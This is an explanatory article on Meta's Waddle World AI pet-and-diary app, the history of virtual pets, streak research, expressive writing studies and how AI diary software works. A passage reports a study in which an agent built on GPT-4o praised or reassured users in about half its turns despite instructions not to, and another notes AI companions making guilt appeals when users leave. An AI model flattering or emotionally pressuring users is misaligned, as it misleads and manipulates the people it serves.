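# Waddle World, Meta's AI virtual pet and journal app

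## What Waddle World is and how it appeared

Waddle World is a free phone app from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Adults use it to raise a small pixel-art animal and tell it about their day, and the app responds with a diary page in the animal's voice and a drawing. Meta offers the app only in the Philippines, on iOS and Android. The company released it quietly, and it became more widely known on 27 October 2026 through a post on X by Matt Navarra, a social media consultant.

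The app combines two older kinds of product. One is the virtual pet, a simulated animal that a user feeds, plays with and raises on a screen or device. Most of the reporters who wrote about Waddle World compared it to the Tamagotchi, the egg-shaped toy that Bandai released in Japan in 1996. Virtual pets usually run on a repeating care loop in which the pet shows a need, the user meets it and the pet responds. The other is the AI diary, a journal in which a language model asks questions, writes entries or comments on them. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to write responses to a user's words. Meta calls the combination a "daily journal disguised as a pet", as quoted in *Meta's Waddle World is a Tamagotchi-like AI pet app* (Moon, 2026).

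AI companions are a related category of products, built on language models, that people talk to for company or emotional support. Meta seems to have worded its description to keep Waddle World out of this category, though a pet that listens to a user's day and answers is similar to an AI companion.

Nearly everything known about the app comes from the text Meta wrote for the two app stores. Langerman (לנגרמן, 2026), in *מטא השיקה את Waddle World*, a Hebrew article on the Israeli site Gadgety, cites the Google Play page and takes screenshots from it. The longest passages of Meta's description are in Sizov's (Сизов, 2026) Ukrainian article *Meta створила додаток для домашніх тварин на основі штучного інтелекту*, which is evidently a translation of a TechCrunch report of 28 October. Punto Informatico's *Un Tamagotchi targato Meta?* paraphrases the same description in Italian, in much the same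 order as Sizov, so the two are probably not independent. None of the three articles describes raising a pet at first hand. What follows is therefore mostly Meta's account of its own app, as relayed by reporters, and the app may behave differently on a phone.

### Raising the pet and telling it about the day

A new user starts with an egg. In the description that Sizov translates, Meta invites people to hatch a virtual pet, visit it whenever they like and let it get to know them. The pet lives in what Meta calls a 16-bit world, meaning the blocky, colourful graphics of game consoles from around 1990. It is unclear whether the user chooses the pet. Sizov and Punto Informatico both write that the user does, but according to TecStudio's *Meta lança Waddle World, app de IA que une pet virtual* (2026), the user hatches an egg and receives a pet. These accounts could both be right if the user chooses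 between eggs.

The user then feeds the animal and plays with it. The reports do not explain what happens to a pet that nobody feeds, which is an odd omission because neglect was central to the early Tamagotchi. Meta writes that a user can stay for two minutes or twenty and the pet will be happy either way. Punto Informatico takes this to mean that the pet never reproaches its owner for being away. That may well be right, but Meta's sentence is about the length of a visit, and a pet could be happy with short visits and still become unhappy after a week without any.

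The diary distinguishes the app from an ordinary pet game. The user describes the day, and the app turns the account into a page. Loupia (2026), in *Meta lance un drôle de Tamagotchi dopé à l'IA qui vous écoute*, describes a diary page in the pet's own words, decorated with a drawing. Punto Informatico likewise mentions a page in the pet's own voice with a small doodle, and Priyadarshini (2026), in *Meta's next cute attempt at forcing AI into your life*, calls the results illustrated diary entries. "Voice" here almost certainly means a style of writing. Sizov's Ukrainian sentence could suggest that the pet records a spoken note, but the other reports all point to a written page.

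Unlike in most diaries, the user chooses only what to tell, and the pet puts it into words. Someone who mentions a missed bus and a good lunch would presumably get back a short piece about them from the point of view of a small animal that heard the story.

Users can probably talk to the pet by voice or text, though reports disagree. Sizov, Punto Informatico and Langerman all give both options, while TecStudio writes that users speak instead of typing. Langerman adds that Meta recommends voice, which probably explains the disagreement, since a hasty rewrite could easily turn a recommendation into a rule. TecStudio is also the least reliable of the four sources. Its article is a rewrite of an Android Headlines piece, published under an account the outlet uses for news produced with the help of AI.

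Meta has not explained how the app makes a page, but apps like this usually do it in a few steps. Software first turns the user's speech into text. The app sends that text to a language model with hidden instructions that describe the pet's character and ask for a short diary entry in the pet's voice. An image model then draws the picture, often from a description that the language model wrote. This is an inference from how other products work, and Waddle World could differ at any step. Its doodles, for instance, might come from a stock of ready-made drawings.

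There is better evidence that the app keeps some of what users tell it. Navarra's post, which Punto Informatico reproduces, says the pet "remembers your conversations", and Meta's line about letting the pet get to know its owner also suggests this. Developers usually build this kind of memory by having the app save facts about a user and give them back to the language model in later conversations, so that the pet can ask, for example, how an exam went.

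The weekly email also requires the app to keep at least some of the week's material. According to Sizov, the pet can send the user an email once a week based on what it has learned about them, and Langerman describes a weekly summary that draws on the information the app has gathered. Navarra lists "personalised postcards" but no email. Punto Informatico reproduces Navarra's post, which mentions the postcards, and describes the email in its own text, without commenting on the difference. The postcard may be a picture in the weekly email, or the postcards may arrive separately inside the app. Which of these is right is unclear from the reports.

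Besides the diary, the app has games that take a few minutes each. Langerman and TecStudio both cite word games and a game of stacking or arranging groceries as examples.

### From a post on X to the press

Navarra called the app an "AI Tamagotchi" in a post on 27 October and said it was available in the Philippines. Engadget published Moon's article the next morning, and Digital Trends, TechCrunch, Punto Informatico and TecStudio followed the same day. Sizov's version appeared on 30 October, Loupia's on the French site Clubic on 31 October and Langerman's on 1 November. The story had run in at least six languages within five days, but the reports that name their sources trace back to Navarra's post and the store pages.

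Waddle World was discovered on the 27th, but it may have been in the stores for some time before then. An earlier Meta app, Pocket, was also available before it was discovered. Engadget's *Meta has released an app for making generative AI games* reports that Alessandro Paluzzi, a developer who takes apps apart to find unannounced features, spotted Pocket before Meta had publicly mentioned it. The analytics firm Appfigures then told TechCrunch that Pocket had been available since 29 June. The reports on Waddle World don't say when it became available.

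Both cases look like a limited launch, in which a company releases a product in one or a few countries to test it before any wider release. That label is inferred from the pattern, since the reporters don't quote Meta using it for Waddle World. Pocket's trial in Brazil was brief, and the app had reached the United States by August, according to Engadget's *Meta's app for creating generative AI minigames is now available*. TecStudio mentions another case, a fashion app called Style Sketch that Meta offers only in Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Waddle World could expand as Pocket did or remain limited to a few countries. Meta is trying many things at once, and *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) counts an events app, whose listing appeared on 1 December, as the company's twelfth new app of the year.

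Sizov's text includes a note, evidently TechCrunch's, that the publication had asked Meta about wider availability and would update the article if Meta answered. Punto Informatico wrote on 28 October that Meta had not replied, and Langerman reported on 1 November that there was still no official word on any expansion. According to TecStudio, Meta has not said whether the app will join its main products or remain an experiment. The reports also do not explain why Meta chose the Philippines.

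### Meta's claims about the app, and how to check them

Meta describes Waddle World largely by what it is not. Meta calls it a pet and a place, not a chatbot, an assistant or a productivity tool. Meta writes that it has no scores to chase and no streaks, which count consecutive days of use and reset to zero when the user misses a day. According to Sizov, Meta also says it does not want to form habits through the app. Punto Informatico finds Meta's insistence that the app involves no obligation almost suspicious.

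Someone with a phone and a store account in the Philippines could test much of this in a week or two, but the rest depends on information only Meta has.

| Meta's statement | A check from outside | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| No streaks | Use the app for several days, skip one, and look for a counter or a lost reward | Any count of consecutive days that Meta keeps for itself |
| No scores | Play each of the short games to the end | Very little |
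| The pet is happy after two minutes or twenty | Compare its behaviour after short visits, long visits and a week away | Changes in later versions |
| Not a chatbot or an assistant | Ask the pet general questions, or for help with a task | The instructions Meta has given the language model |
| For adults only | Read the age label in the store and see what the app asks at sign-up | How many minors get in anyway |
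| No wish to form habits | None | Meta's internal targets for the app |

The statement about habits is the hardest to assess, because it concerns Meta's intentions. Leaving out streaks removes one familiar way of bringing people back each day. But the phrase Moon quotes describes the app as a *daily* journal, which works best for someone in the habit of keeping it, and the weekly email reaches users when they are not in the app. Neither fact shows that Meta is being insincere, since it may mean only that it wants people to return without punishing them for staying away. The number and tone of the app's notifications would be better evidence of its intentions than the absence of a streak counter, but the reports don't mention notifications.

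Meta's claim that Waddle World is not a chatbot depends partly on the definition. The app probably is one if the word covers any software that holds a conversation, since TecStudio writes that the pet answers the user and Langerman writes of voice conversations with it. A pet that only asks about the user's day and writes it down would not count if the word means a general-purpose program that will discuss any subject. Langerman also writes that Meta denies the app is a traditional companion bot. That denial would matter more, given the lawsuits over AI companions, but "companion" seems to be Langerman's interpretation, because the passages that Sizov and Punto Informatico reproduce contain only the word "chatbot".

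The press has suggested that Meta's caution is a response to lawsuits against Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that their products harmed teenagers. Sizov writes that Meta may want to stay away from companion apps for that reason. Punto Informatico makes the same point with less doubt, saying that the age limit and the "not a chatbot" line are no accident. This is a plausible guess, and the age limit fits it, but Meta has not given this reason in any of the reports.

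### What Meta has not disclosed

The largest gap in the reports is that they do not name the AI models that write the pages and make the drawings. Nobody reports that the app uses Muse, the family of AI models that shares its name with Meta's personal AI agent, though that is the natural guess. Langerman and Punto Informatico mention Muse only when passing on speculation that the app is a trial run for a Tamagotchi-like gadget, which Langerman identifies as the Muse Charm that Meta announced in September.

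Several other points that would matter to a user are also missing from the published accounts:

- when the app first appeared in the stores, and how many people have installed it
- which languages the pet understands, an obvious question in a country where many people move between English, Filipino and a regional language in the course of a day
- whether the pet can fall ill, leave or die
- whether the user can correct a diary page that gets the day wrong, or delete what the pet has learned
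- how Meta checks that a user is 18
- how the pet responds when a user tells it about something serious, such as a bereavement or thoughts of self-harm
- how long Meta keeps recordings and entries, and whether it uses them for advertising
- how Meta means to pay for an app that costs nothing

Anyone in the Philippines with the app could answer some of these questions in an afternoon. The plans for making money would have to come from Meta. The number of installations could come from Meta or from an analytics firm such as the one that dated Pocket.

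## Virtual pets from the Tamagotchi to talking AI pets, 1996 to 2026

Bandai released the Tamagotchi in Japan on 23 November 1996 and in the United States in May 1997. Akihiro Yokoi of WiZ and Aki Maita of Bandai invented it. It was a plastic egg on a keychain, with three buttons and a tiny grey screen showing an animal drawn in a few dots. Most later virtual pets, including Waddle World, borrow from its rules.

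### How the Tamagotchi worked

The Tamagotchi's owner set the clock, and about five minutes later an egg on the screen hatched. Four hearts measured the pet's hunger and another four its happiness. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, by Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues at MIT, reproduces the instruction book, according to which the hearts start out empty and the owner fills them by feeding the pet or playing with it. The hearts emptied again as time passed. The pet also left droppings, and it could fall ill if nobody cleaned them up or if it ate too many snacks.

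Smithsonian Magazine's *Keeping Tamagotchi Alive* describes how the toy beeped in real time when the pet wanted something. Sometimes it beeped when the pet was neither hungry nor unhappy, and the owner was then supposed to scold the pet, which filled a separate discipline meter. Over several days the pet grew through baby, child and teenage stages into one of six adults. A neglected pet became what the instruction book calls "an unattractive alien", while a well-kept one became a well-behaved adult that needed less attention.

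Neglect could also kill the pet, and in the first two versions this could happen in less than half a day. The Japanese toy then showed a ghost and a headstone, while in the American one the pet became an angel and returned to its home planet. The owner could start again with a new egg. The toy had no off switch, and the owner could pause it only by opening the clock setting and leaving it there.

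Yokoi intended the pet to be a lot of trouble. Disegno's *Preteen Dreams* quotes a 1997 New York Times interview in which Yokoi said pets are cute only 20 to 30 per cent of the time and the rest is work, but that people start to love them by taking care of them.

Bandai sold 400,000 Tamagotchis in 1996, 10 million by July 1997 and nearly 40 million by spring 1998, about half of them in Japan. Then the craze ended, and the company, which had made far too many, lost 6 billion yen. It revived the brand in 2004, and total sales had reached 98.1 million by 2025.

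The pets could die in half a day, so children took them to class, and many schools banned them. Disegno repeats a report that some children dropped their pencils during a timed standardised test. Other children left their pets with their parents, and Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, recalls the beeping as background noise in business meetings. Smithsonian Magazine describes parents unsettled by their children's grief when a pet died, and quotes the psychologist Andrew Cohen, who saw in it "a real sense of loss and a mourning process". In Britain, Tes' *Dead as the Tamagotchi* dismissed the alarm as moral panic, arguing that cyber-pets were dolls on which children acted out gratitude and rage, as they always had. Both sides relied on anecdotes, but the bans and the parents on feeding duty suggest that even a toy that could not talk could change a family's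 routine.

### A care loop in numbers

Suppose a virtual pet has a hunger meter that runs from 0 to 100 and falls by 5 points an hour. A meal fills the meter, which is empty again after 20 hours without food. These figures are invented, and the original Tamagotchi needed feeding more often.

The owner feeds the pet at 8 a.m. on Monday, then leaves until 8 a.m. on Wednesday. The meter reaches zero at 4 a.m. on Tuesday in every game, but what happens next depends on the game's rules.

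| Rule | During the absence | On Wednesday at 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| The pet dies after 12 hours at zero | It dies at 4 p.m. on Tuesday | The owner has lost the pet and all its growth, and starts again with an egg |
| The game keeps a streak, which stood at 30 on Monday | The count drops to zero when Tuesday ends | The pet is hungry but alive, and the count starts again at 1 |
| There is no penalty | The meter stays at zero | A meal fills the meter, and the owner has lost nothing |

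A pet that can die must be fed within 32 hours of its last meal, whereas a streak requires a visit every calendar day. An owner who visits at 8 a.m. on Monday and 11 p.m. on Tuesday keeps the streak, but the pet would die during the 39-hour gap. An owner who visits at 11 p.m. on Monday and 1 a.m. on Wednesday loses the streak by missing Tuesday, although the pet would survive the 26-hour gap.

Under both rules, owners have more to lose as time passes, because an older pet or a longer count matters more to them. Once the loss has happened, another day away does no further harm, so they have less reason than before to hurry back. A game with no penalty has no deadline, but a missed day can still delay progress. For example, if the pet needs seven days with a meal before it grows, missing Tuesday postpones the growth by a day.

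Meta's description of Waddle World is closest to the no-penalty rule, but it does not cover how the pet behaves after a long absence. Bandai moved partway toward that rule by giving later Tamagotchis a proper pause function, which it then replaced with a babysitter that owners paid for.

### Why people grow attached to simulated animals

Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist and ethnographer, began field research on digital pets in 1997. She calls them relational artifacts, meaning objects that appear to have states of mind that depend on how people treat them. A child has to imagine everything a teddy bear feels, whereas a Tamagotchi makes demands. In Turkle's account, people become attached because these demands get them to act as parents, and she calls nurturance the "killer app" of bonding with computers.

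Some of the evidence comes from Furby, a furry toy released in 1998 that at first spoke an invented language and gradually switched to English. Turkle gave Furbies to 30 children of elementary school age to take home. An early news report on the research, *As Robot Pets and Dolls Multiply, Children React in New Ways*, describes how Turkle and a colleague, Audley, watched children aged 5 to 10 play with Furbies at after-school centres around Boston, and asked families who took one home to keep diaries. The researchers repeatedly asked the children whether the toy was alive and whether it knew them. Many decided it was alive "in a Furby kind of way". When the toys began to break, most of the 30 children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby cured.

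Most of these children were also convinced that they had taught their Furby to speak English, but Turkle and colleagues point out that the toy produced the same simple English phrases whatever language a child spoke to it. If believing they have taught a toy helps children bond with it, an AI pet that repeats details from its owner's life might create a stronger bond than a Furby did, though this is a guess.

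Knowing how a machine works seems to make little difference to how people treat it. In 2001 the MIT team introduced children to Cog, a humanoid robot. Cog's main developer then spent about half an hour explaining its mechanics and let each child control it. Within minutes the children were treating Cog as a playmate again. If adults respond similarly, a notice in an app that the pet is only software would probably not change much either.

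Turkle and colleagues describe their robot research as "exploratory and qualitative" rather than experimental. Families volunteered after seeing an invitation, each child spent about 50 minutes with a robot, and the researchers were in the room for much of that time. Without a comparison group whose toys made no demands, it is impossible to tell how much of the attachment came from caring for the toy rather than from its novelty or looks. The work is good evidence that children bond with such toys and of how they talk about them, but weaker evidence for Turkle's explanation.

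Later research used questionnaires to study players of Nintendogs, a Nintendo game about raising a puppy. Simon Fraser University's *The Socio-emotional Effects of a Computer-simulated Animal on Children's Empathy* found that 51 children aged 9 to 11 scored higher on empathy after three weeks of play than before. Scores also tended to differ between children who played more and those who played less, and many children formed bonds with the puppies, which the researchers had not expected. The rise in scores could have other causes, such as the children guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Nintendogs players also report some companionship from their virtual dogs, though significantly less than owners of real dogs and cats do. Only 80 of the 605 players contacted answered the relevant questions, and they were probably the keener ones.

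There is less evidence on adults, the only people Waddle World is meant for. Turkle describes Jonathan, a 74-year-old nursing-home resident who wished his robotic baby doll were smarter because he would rather discuss his problems with a robot than with a person. He said the robot would not criticise him. Turkle also discusses Eliza, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that turned users' statements into questions. Turkle originally found it no more threatening than "an interactive diary", but later thought this view may have underestimated the connection people felt. Users confided in Eliza even though it had no needs for them to meet. Waddle World combines that appeal with the Tamagotchi's, since its users both confide in the pet and look after it.

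### What happens when a streak breaks

Jackie Silverman, a marketing researcher at the University of Delaware, became interested in streaks on a trip to a brewery. According to UDaily's *How streaks motivate us*, her husband had been faithfully recording his craft beers in an app, but did not bother that day because he had forgotten the week before. Silverman and Barasch (2022) followed this up in *On or Off Track* with seven studies of what they call logged streaks, in which an app records that someone has done the same thing at least three times in a row.

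The researchers kept people's behaviour the same and changed only the record of it. *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*, their summary in INSEAD Knowledge, describes one of their studies, which had more than 4,000 participants in total. Everyone in this study did three strength exercises, logged them in an app and then did a fourth. The app notified some of them that it had not logged the fourth. When they chose what to do next, 66.23 per cent of those with an unbroken log picked another strength exercise, against 57.86 per cent of those with a broken one. The gap of about eight points is modest, but the log alone produced it, since everybody knew they had done all four.

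That result could mean that intact streaks encourage people, broken ones discourage them, or both. An experiment with a language app points to both. Highlighting an intact run of Portuguese questions made people more likely to continue, and highlighting a broken run made them less likely to. The difference between intact and broken streaks was larger when people blamed themselves for the break and smaller when they could repair it. Almost half were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advertisement, to save or restore a streak. The language-learning app Duolingo lets users buy a "streak freeze" in advance with its in-app currency, much like paying for a Tamagotchi babysitter.

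Most of these experiments simulated an app and looked at what people chose next, rather than following them through months of use. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, provides longer-term evidence. In May 2016 it removed two streak counters from user profiles without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) reconstructed the daily activity of 433,138 programmers before and after the change. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4 per cent of those begun in early 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0 per cent of those begun in early 2017. Other things may have changed in that year, but the number of long streaks also dropped sharply right after GitHub removed the counters.

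The counters seem to have changed what people did as well as how often. Within streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days with only one contribution fell from 36 to 32 per cent after the counters were removed, which suggests some programmers had been doing the minimum to keep their streaks going. Yet a group who had signed up to code for 100 days in a row still completed 100-day streaks without a counter, and many stopped almost exactly at 100. Moldon and colleagues think the challenge's journal may have helped them keep count.

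### Whether a pet without streaks still creates pressure

The GitHub result suggests that leaving streaks out of Waddle World removes some pressure. But the Tamagotchi had no streak counter either, and children still took it to school because the pet itself kept them coming back.

After an absence, Waddle World's pet might make its owner feel guilty without dying, just by showing a sad face or writing a diary page about how long the day was without them. Some AI companions make similar appeals when a user says goodbye. The reports on Waddle World don't describe anything like this, and Meta's promise of a happy pet suggests that the company wants to avoid it. The diary itself could create a milder pressure if its pages are dated and in order, because a user could see the gaps, just as the GitHub programmers could probably count days in their journals.

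A user may also return simply because the pet is growing or the next page might be funny. This is appeal more than pressure, but it can outlast its usefulness. *Why do I continue to use an app daily* (Zhou and Zhu, 2026) is an autoethnography, a study in which researchers analyse their own experience, here through diary entries and later reflection. It covers nine months of using a self-care app with a virtual pet, during a period of seasonal depression. At first the app improved self-care and well-being. Later the rewards themselves became the reason to open it, which Zhou and Zhu call technology addiction. A personal record cannot show how common this pattern is or how much the pet contributed to it, but this one is some of the most relevant evidence for Waddle World because it covers months of using a similar app.

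Leaving out streaks is kinder to users than a counter that resets, and it may also help Meta keep them using the app for years. INSEAD Knowledge advises companies not to draw attention to broken streaks, because people who notice the break are more likely to give up. An app without streaks avoids this problem, since someone who forgets it for a fortnight can come back without having failed at anything.

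### Finch, and pets that talk

Finch is a self-care app in which users look after a virtual bird by completing tasks for their own benefit, rather than interrupting their day to feed it as Tamagotchi owners had to. Internet Matters' *What is Finch app?* gives exercising, tidying and getting in touch with relatives as examples. The tasks earn "rainbow stones", which buy clothes and furniture for the bird. According to Pratt Institute's design critique *Finch* (2025), the bird grows as the user completes tasks, check-ins and reflections, so its progress mirrors the user's.

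Finch also asks about the user's mood several times a day and offers prompts for written reflections. When the user reports a bad mood, Finch offers optional exercises, and it links to a website with confidential helplines. Engadget's *This self-care virtual pet is helping me get my act together* describes Finch as the first app of its type to hold the writer's interest for long. Finch combined a pet with a journal before Waddle World appeared, but Finch's users write the reflections themselves.

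Other developers have used a language model or something similar to let the pet hold a conversation. The closest to Waddle World is SuperPals, an iPhone app from Dot LLC. According to the developer's description on the App Store's *SuperPals* page, the user talks to an egg and imagines what is inside, which can be any creature. The pet chats, remembers what the user shares and makes objects out of it, so someone who mentions a favourite cake may find that cake in the game and feed it to the pet. The description also includes the line "The more you share, the closer you become", which ties affection to disclosure more openly than anything in Meta's published wording. The page shows only three ratings, so SuperPals is a useful precedent for the design but not evidence of how people respond to it.

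In Widdle Pupper, a puppy app from Tucuxi, the puppy's collar translates its barks into words only while its happiness, energy and fullness are all above 50, according to the App Store's *Widdle Pupper* page. With the hunger meter in the example above, the puppy would lose its speech ten hours after a meal and get it back when fed. This is a mild penalty by Tamagotchi standards, but it could matter more to an owner who enjoys the conversation. The App Store's *Friends* page describes a third app, which lets couples and friends raise an AI-powered penguin called Pengu together. That app is also available in the Philippines, so Waddle World is not the first talking AI pet there.

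*Act-as-Pet* (2025) tested how well 28 language models play a pet, using more than 7,500 examples of tasks such as planning the pet's activities, holding conversations that depend on memory and responding to a user's feelings. The results varied widely and depended partly on the size of the model. Newer models would probably do better. The test doesn't measure how fond people become of a pet, and people grew fond of the Tamagotchi even though it had only simple graphics and beeps.

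Waddle World shares most of its features with these earlier pets. The egg, the feeding and the small games go back to the Tamagotchi, Finch already had check-ins about the user's day, and SuperPals has a pet that remembers conversations and turns them into things, so that a remark about a cake becomes food for the pet. Waddle World also turns a whole day into a finished diary page that its owner can read again months later. These pages could change what the user is attached to, because someone who leaves after a year may be leaving a year of diary behind, whereas the owner of a dead Tamagotchi could hatch another in minutes.

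## Diary writing and AI diaries, 1986 to 2026

The diary page is Waddle World's main addition to the virtual pet. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether putting troubles into words improves health, mostly through expressive writing, in which people write about their feelings and troubles for a few minutes on several days. Their results are the best available guide to whether an app like this could help its users, but the comparison is imperfect because Waddle World's users only tell the pet about their day, and software writes the page.

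### The first expressive writing experiment

James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall, psychologists at Southern Methodist University, suspected that keeping quiet about a painful experience strains the body and eventually makes people ill. They described their test of this idea in *Confronting a Traumatic Event* (1986). On four consecutive evenings in November 1983, 46 psychology students each wrote alone in a cubicle for 15 minutes. They marked their essays only with a number and left them in a box, and nobody commented on them.

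The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. Three groups wrote about upsetting experiences from their own lives, and the fourth described ordinary things such as their shoes or their living room. The student health centre counted each student's visits for illness from late August until the experiment and for the six months after it.

| Group | What the students wrote about | Average visits before | Average visits after |
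|---|---|---|---|
| Control (12 students) | Ordinary objects | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Feelings only (12) | How the experience made them feel, but not what happened | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Facts only (11) | What happened, but not how they felt | 0.27 | 1.45 |
| Facts and feelings (11) | Both | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Visits rose in every group except the one that wrote about both facts and feelings. Some rise was to be expected, since the second period was more than twice as long as the first. The 11 students who wrote about both made about six visits before the experiment and six after it, while the 12 in the control group went from about four to about sixteen. The result therefore depends on about a dozen visits, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

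Students who wrote about both the facts of painful events and their feelings about them were in a noticeably worse mood straight afterwards, and any benefit came later. The control group felt slightly better straight after writing.

Pennebaker and Beall called their findings "promising rather than definitive" and gave two reasons for caution besides the small numbers. After the last session, they told the students that writing might improve health, which could have made some of them less inclined to see a doctor. Some students also kept writing on their own, so the benefit may have come from months of writing rather than the one hour in the study.

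### What later studies found

Researchers have since repeated the experiment many times and averaged the results in meta-analyses. They often report the average as *d*, the gap between people who did the writing and people who didn't, relative to how much people vary. A *d* of 0 means writing made no difference. In Smyth's 1998 meta-analysis of healthy people, *d* was 0.47, which means a randomly chosen writer would be better off than a randomly chosen non-writer about 63 times in 100.

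Frattaroli's much larger 2006 meta-analysis put the figure at only 0.15. With an effect of that size, a writer would do better than someone in the control group about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. *Meta analysis of Writing Therapy*, a forum post about Frattaroli's work, counts 146 studies in it and praises its handling of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and leave out the rest.

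Guo's 2023 meta-analysis, one of the most recent, covered 31 trials with 4,012 participants. It found that writing reduced anxiety, depression and stress by a small but statistically significant amount, according to Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*. Simply Psychology also lists meta-analyses that showed no psychological improvement, including *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018), which combined 39 trials in physically healthy adults. Across 11 trials in Asian populations, with 1,188 participants, the average effect was about 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. This result is relevant to Waddle World because Meta offers it only in the Philippines, though the trials may not have included any Filipinos.

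Expressive writing may help some people more than its small average effect suggests. *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* (Rude, Lantrip and colleagues, 2023) examined why the results are so hard to repeat, and found that people did better when they were more engaged in the writing and when the instructions encouraged them to accept their emotions. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, a 2026 review, also describes selective benefits, mostly for stress, depressive symptoms and distress after trauma. If engagement matters, having a virtual pet do the writing could reduce the benefit.

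Most days contain no trauma, so research on writing about cheerful subjects may be more relevant to what people tell Waddle World. *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations* (Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 studies of writing about subjects such as gratitude or one's best possible future. The most consistent gains were in well-being and positive feelings. Results for stress, anxiety and physical health were less consistent, so a cheerful diary may be better at increasing positive feelings than at relieving stress or anxiety.

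### How software turns talk into a diary page

Meta has not published Waddle World's design, so the steps below follow documented systems.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics*, reviewed 45 studies of tools that use language models to help people track and reflect on their feelings. Thirteen of the studies concerned journaling tools, three of which draw pictures from the entries. Most of the tools convert all input to text before passing it to the language model. Liu and colleagues warn that this step-by-step processing loses information and carries errors from one stage to the next.

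For example, a user might tell the pet, "My boss changed my shift again, so I missed Ana's recital. She said it was fine."

The app's transcript keeps the speaker's words, apart from an occasional misheard name, but loses their tone. It would omit a sigh before "fine", for example, even though the sigh changes the meaning of the sentence. *I'm Fine, But My Voice Isn't* (2026) describes ReflectJournal, an experimental iPhone journal that compares a speaker's words with their tone and prompts the speaker about mismatches. Its developers had tested the method only on synthetic voices, so it is unclear how well it works on real people. A model that processes sound directly could also keep some of the tone.

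The app sends the text with hidden instructions, called the system prompt. These might include a name, a childlike vocabulary and a cheerful temperament for the pet, and a requirement to keep pages under 80 words. The model retains nothing between requests, so each request must also include anything the pet should know about its owner.

Developers cannot assume that a model will follow its system prompt. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17,930 turns of conversation between young adults and an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent mostly obeyed rules that can be checked by counting. When the prompt limited replies to two sentences, for example, 72 per cent of them complied. Rules about manner had much less effect. The same prompt told the agent not to be overly agreeable, but it praised or reassured people in 51.7 per cent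 of its turns. It was also told to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged people in only 1.2 per cent of turns. Newer models may do better, but Meta's pet could still flatter users despite instructions not to, and only a systematic check of its conversations would reveal this.

The app uses a language model to pick out facts worth keeping in stored memory. From the example, it might save "The user works shifts" and "The user has a daughter called Ana". The second is a guess, since Ana could be a niece or a friend. *Do LLMs Understand Why We Write Diaries?* (2025), which tested how well models find people's reasons for keeping a diary, reports a similar kind of mistake, in which the models sometimes misidentified the author when an entry referred to somebody else's diary. Unlike a mistake in a single page, a mistake in stored memory can reappear in many later pages.

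The app first retrieves a few stored facts that seem useful and adds them to the request. The model then writes the page, perhaps starting with "My human missed Ana's recital today." One model can do all this, or developers can divide the work among several AI agents, as in *StorySage* (2025), which turns conversations into an autobiography.

To make the drawing, the language model and the image model both have to add details the user never mentioned. For example, a picture of Ana's recital may show a small girl at a piano even if Ana is an adult who plays the violin.

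For a weekly message, the app can gather the week's material and ask the model for a short letter. If the app used the finished pages rather than the user's own words, the letter would summarise the pet's retelling of the week, including any mistakes in it.

All of this can happen on a company's servers or, if the model is small enough, on the user's own device. *Journaling with large language models* (2025) proposes running the model on the device for health diaries so that the entries stay with the user. The reports on Waddle World don't describe where its models run.

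### Which memory the pet would mention

After a few months the app may hold hundreds of facts about someone, too many to be useful in every request. *Generative Agents*, a 2023 paper about simulated characters living in a small virtual town, gives a simple rule for choosing among them. The software gives each memory three scores and adds them up:

score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score falls as time passes. Importance is a language model's rating of how much the event matters, so a bereavement is rated higher than a lunch. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to what the user has just said. The memories with the highest total scores go into the request.

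Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1 and the recency score halves every seven days. The user from the example now tells the pet that Ana has another recital on Saturday. The app has three memories to choose from. All the numbers are invented.

| Memory | Age | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user had noodles for lunch | 1 day | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
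| The user missed Ana's last recital | 14 days | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| The user's grandmother died | 28 days | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.26 |

The missed recital wins easily, and the pet might hope that the boss leaves Saturday alone. This would probably strike the user as thoughtful.

The rule works less well when the user has little to say. If the user reports only a quiet day, no memory is especially relevant, and all three might score 0.10 for relevance. The pet would then bring up the grandmother's death, which ranks first with 1.16, ahead of the noodles, which stay at 1.11, and the recital, which drops to 0.95.

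It could also keep doing so, because some designs count recency from the last time the software used a memory, not from the event. In such a design, the memory of the death would score 0.91 for recency the next day and about 2.01 in total, well ahead of everything else if that evening were also quiet.

Developers can prevent this by changing the weights, keeping painful subjects out of unprompted remarks, or letting users delete memories. The rule does not account for whether someone wants to be reminded. It is not known whether Waddle World uses scores like these, but any app that stores more memories than it can use needs a way to choose among them.

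### Trials of AI diaries

Three systems from 2024 are typical of the early research. MindfulDiary used GPT-4 to help psychiatric patients talk through their day in a four-week field study, and *Micro-narratives* (2025) reports that patients received it well. DiaryMate suggested sentences while people wrote. MindScape adapted its questions to behaviour detected by the user's phone. As Nepal and colleagues point out, most studies of this kind are short and small and have no comparison group, so they can show that people like an AI diary but not that it works better than a notebook. Liu and colleagues also found that the participants in these studies were mostly young people on university campuses.

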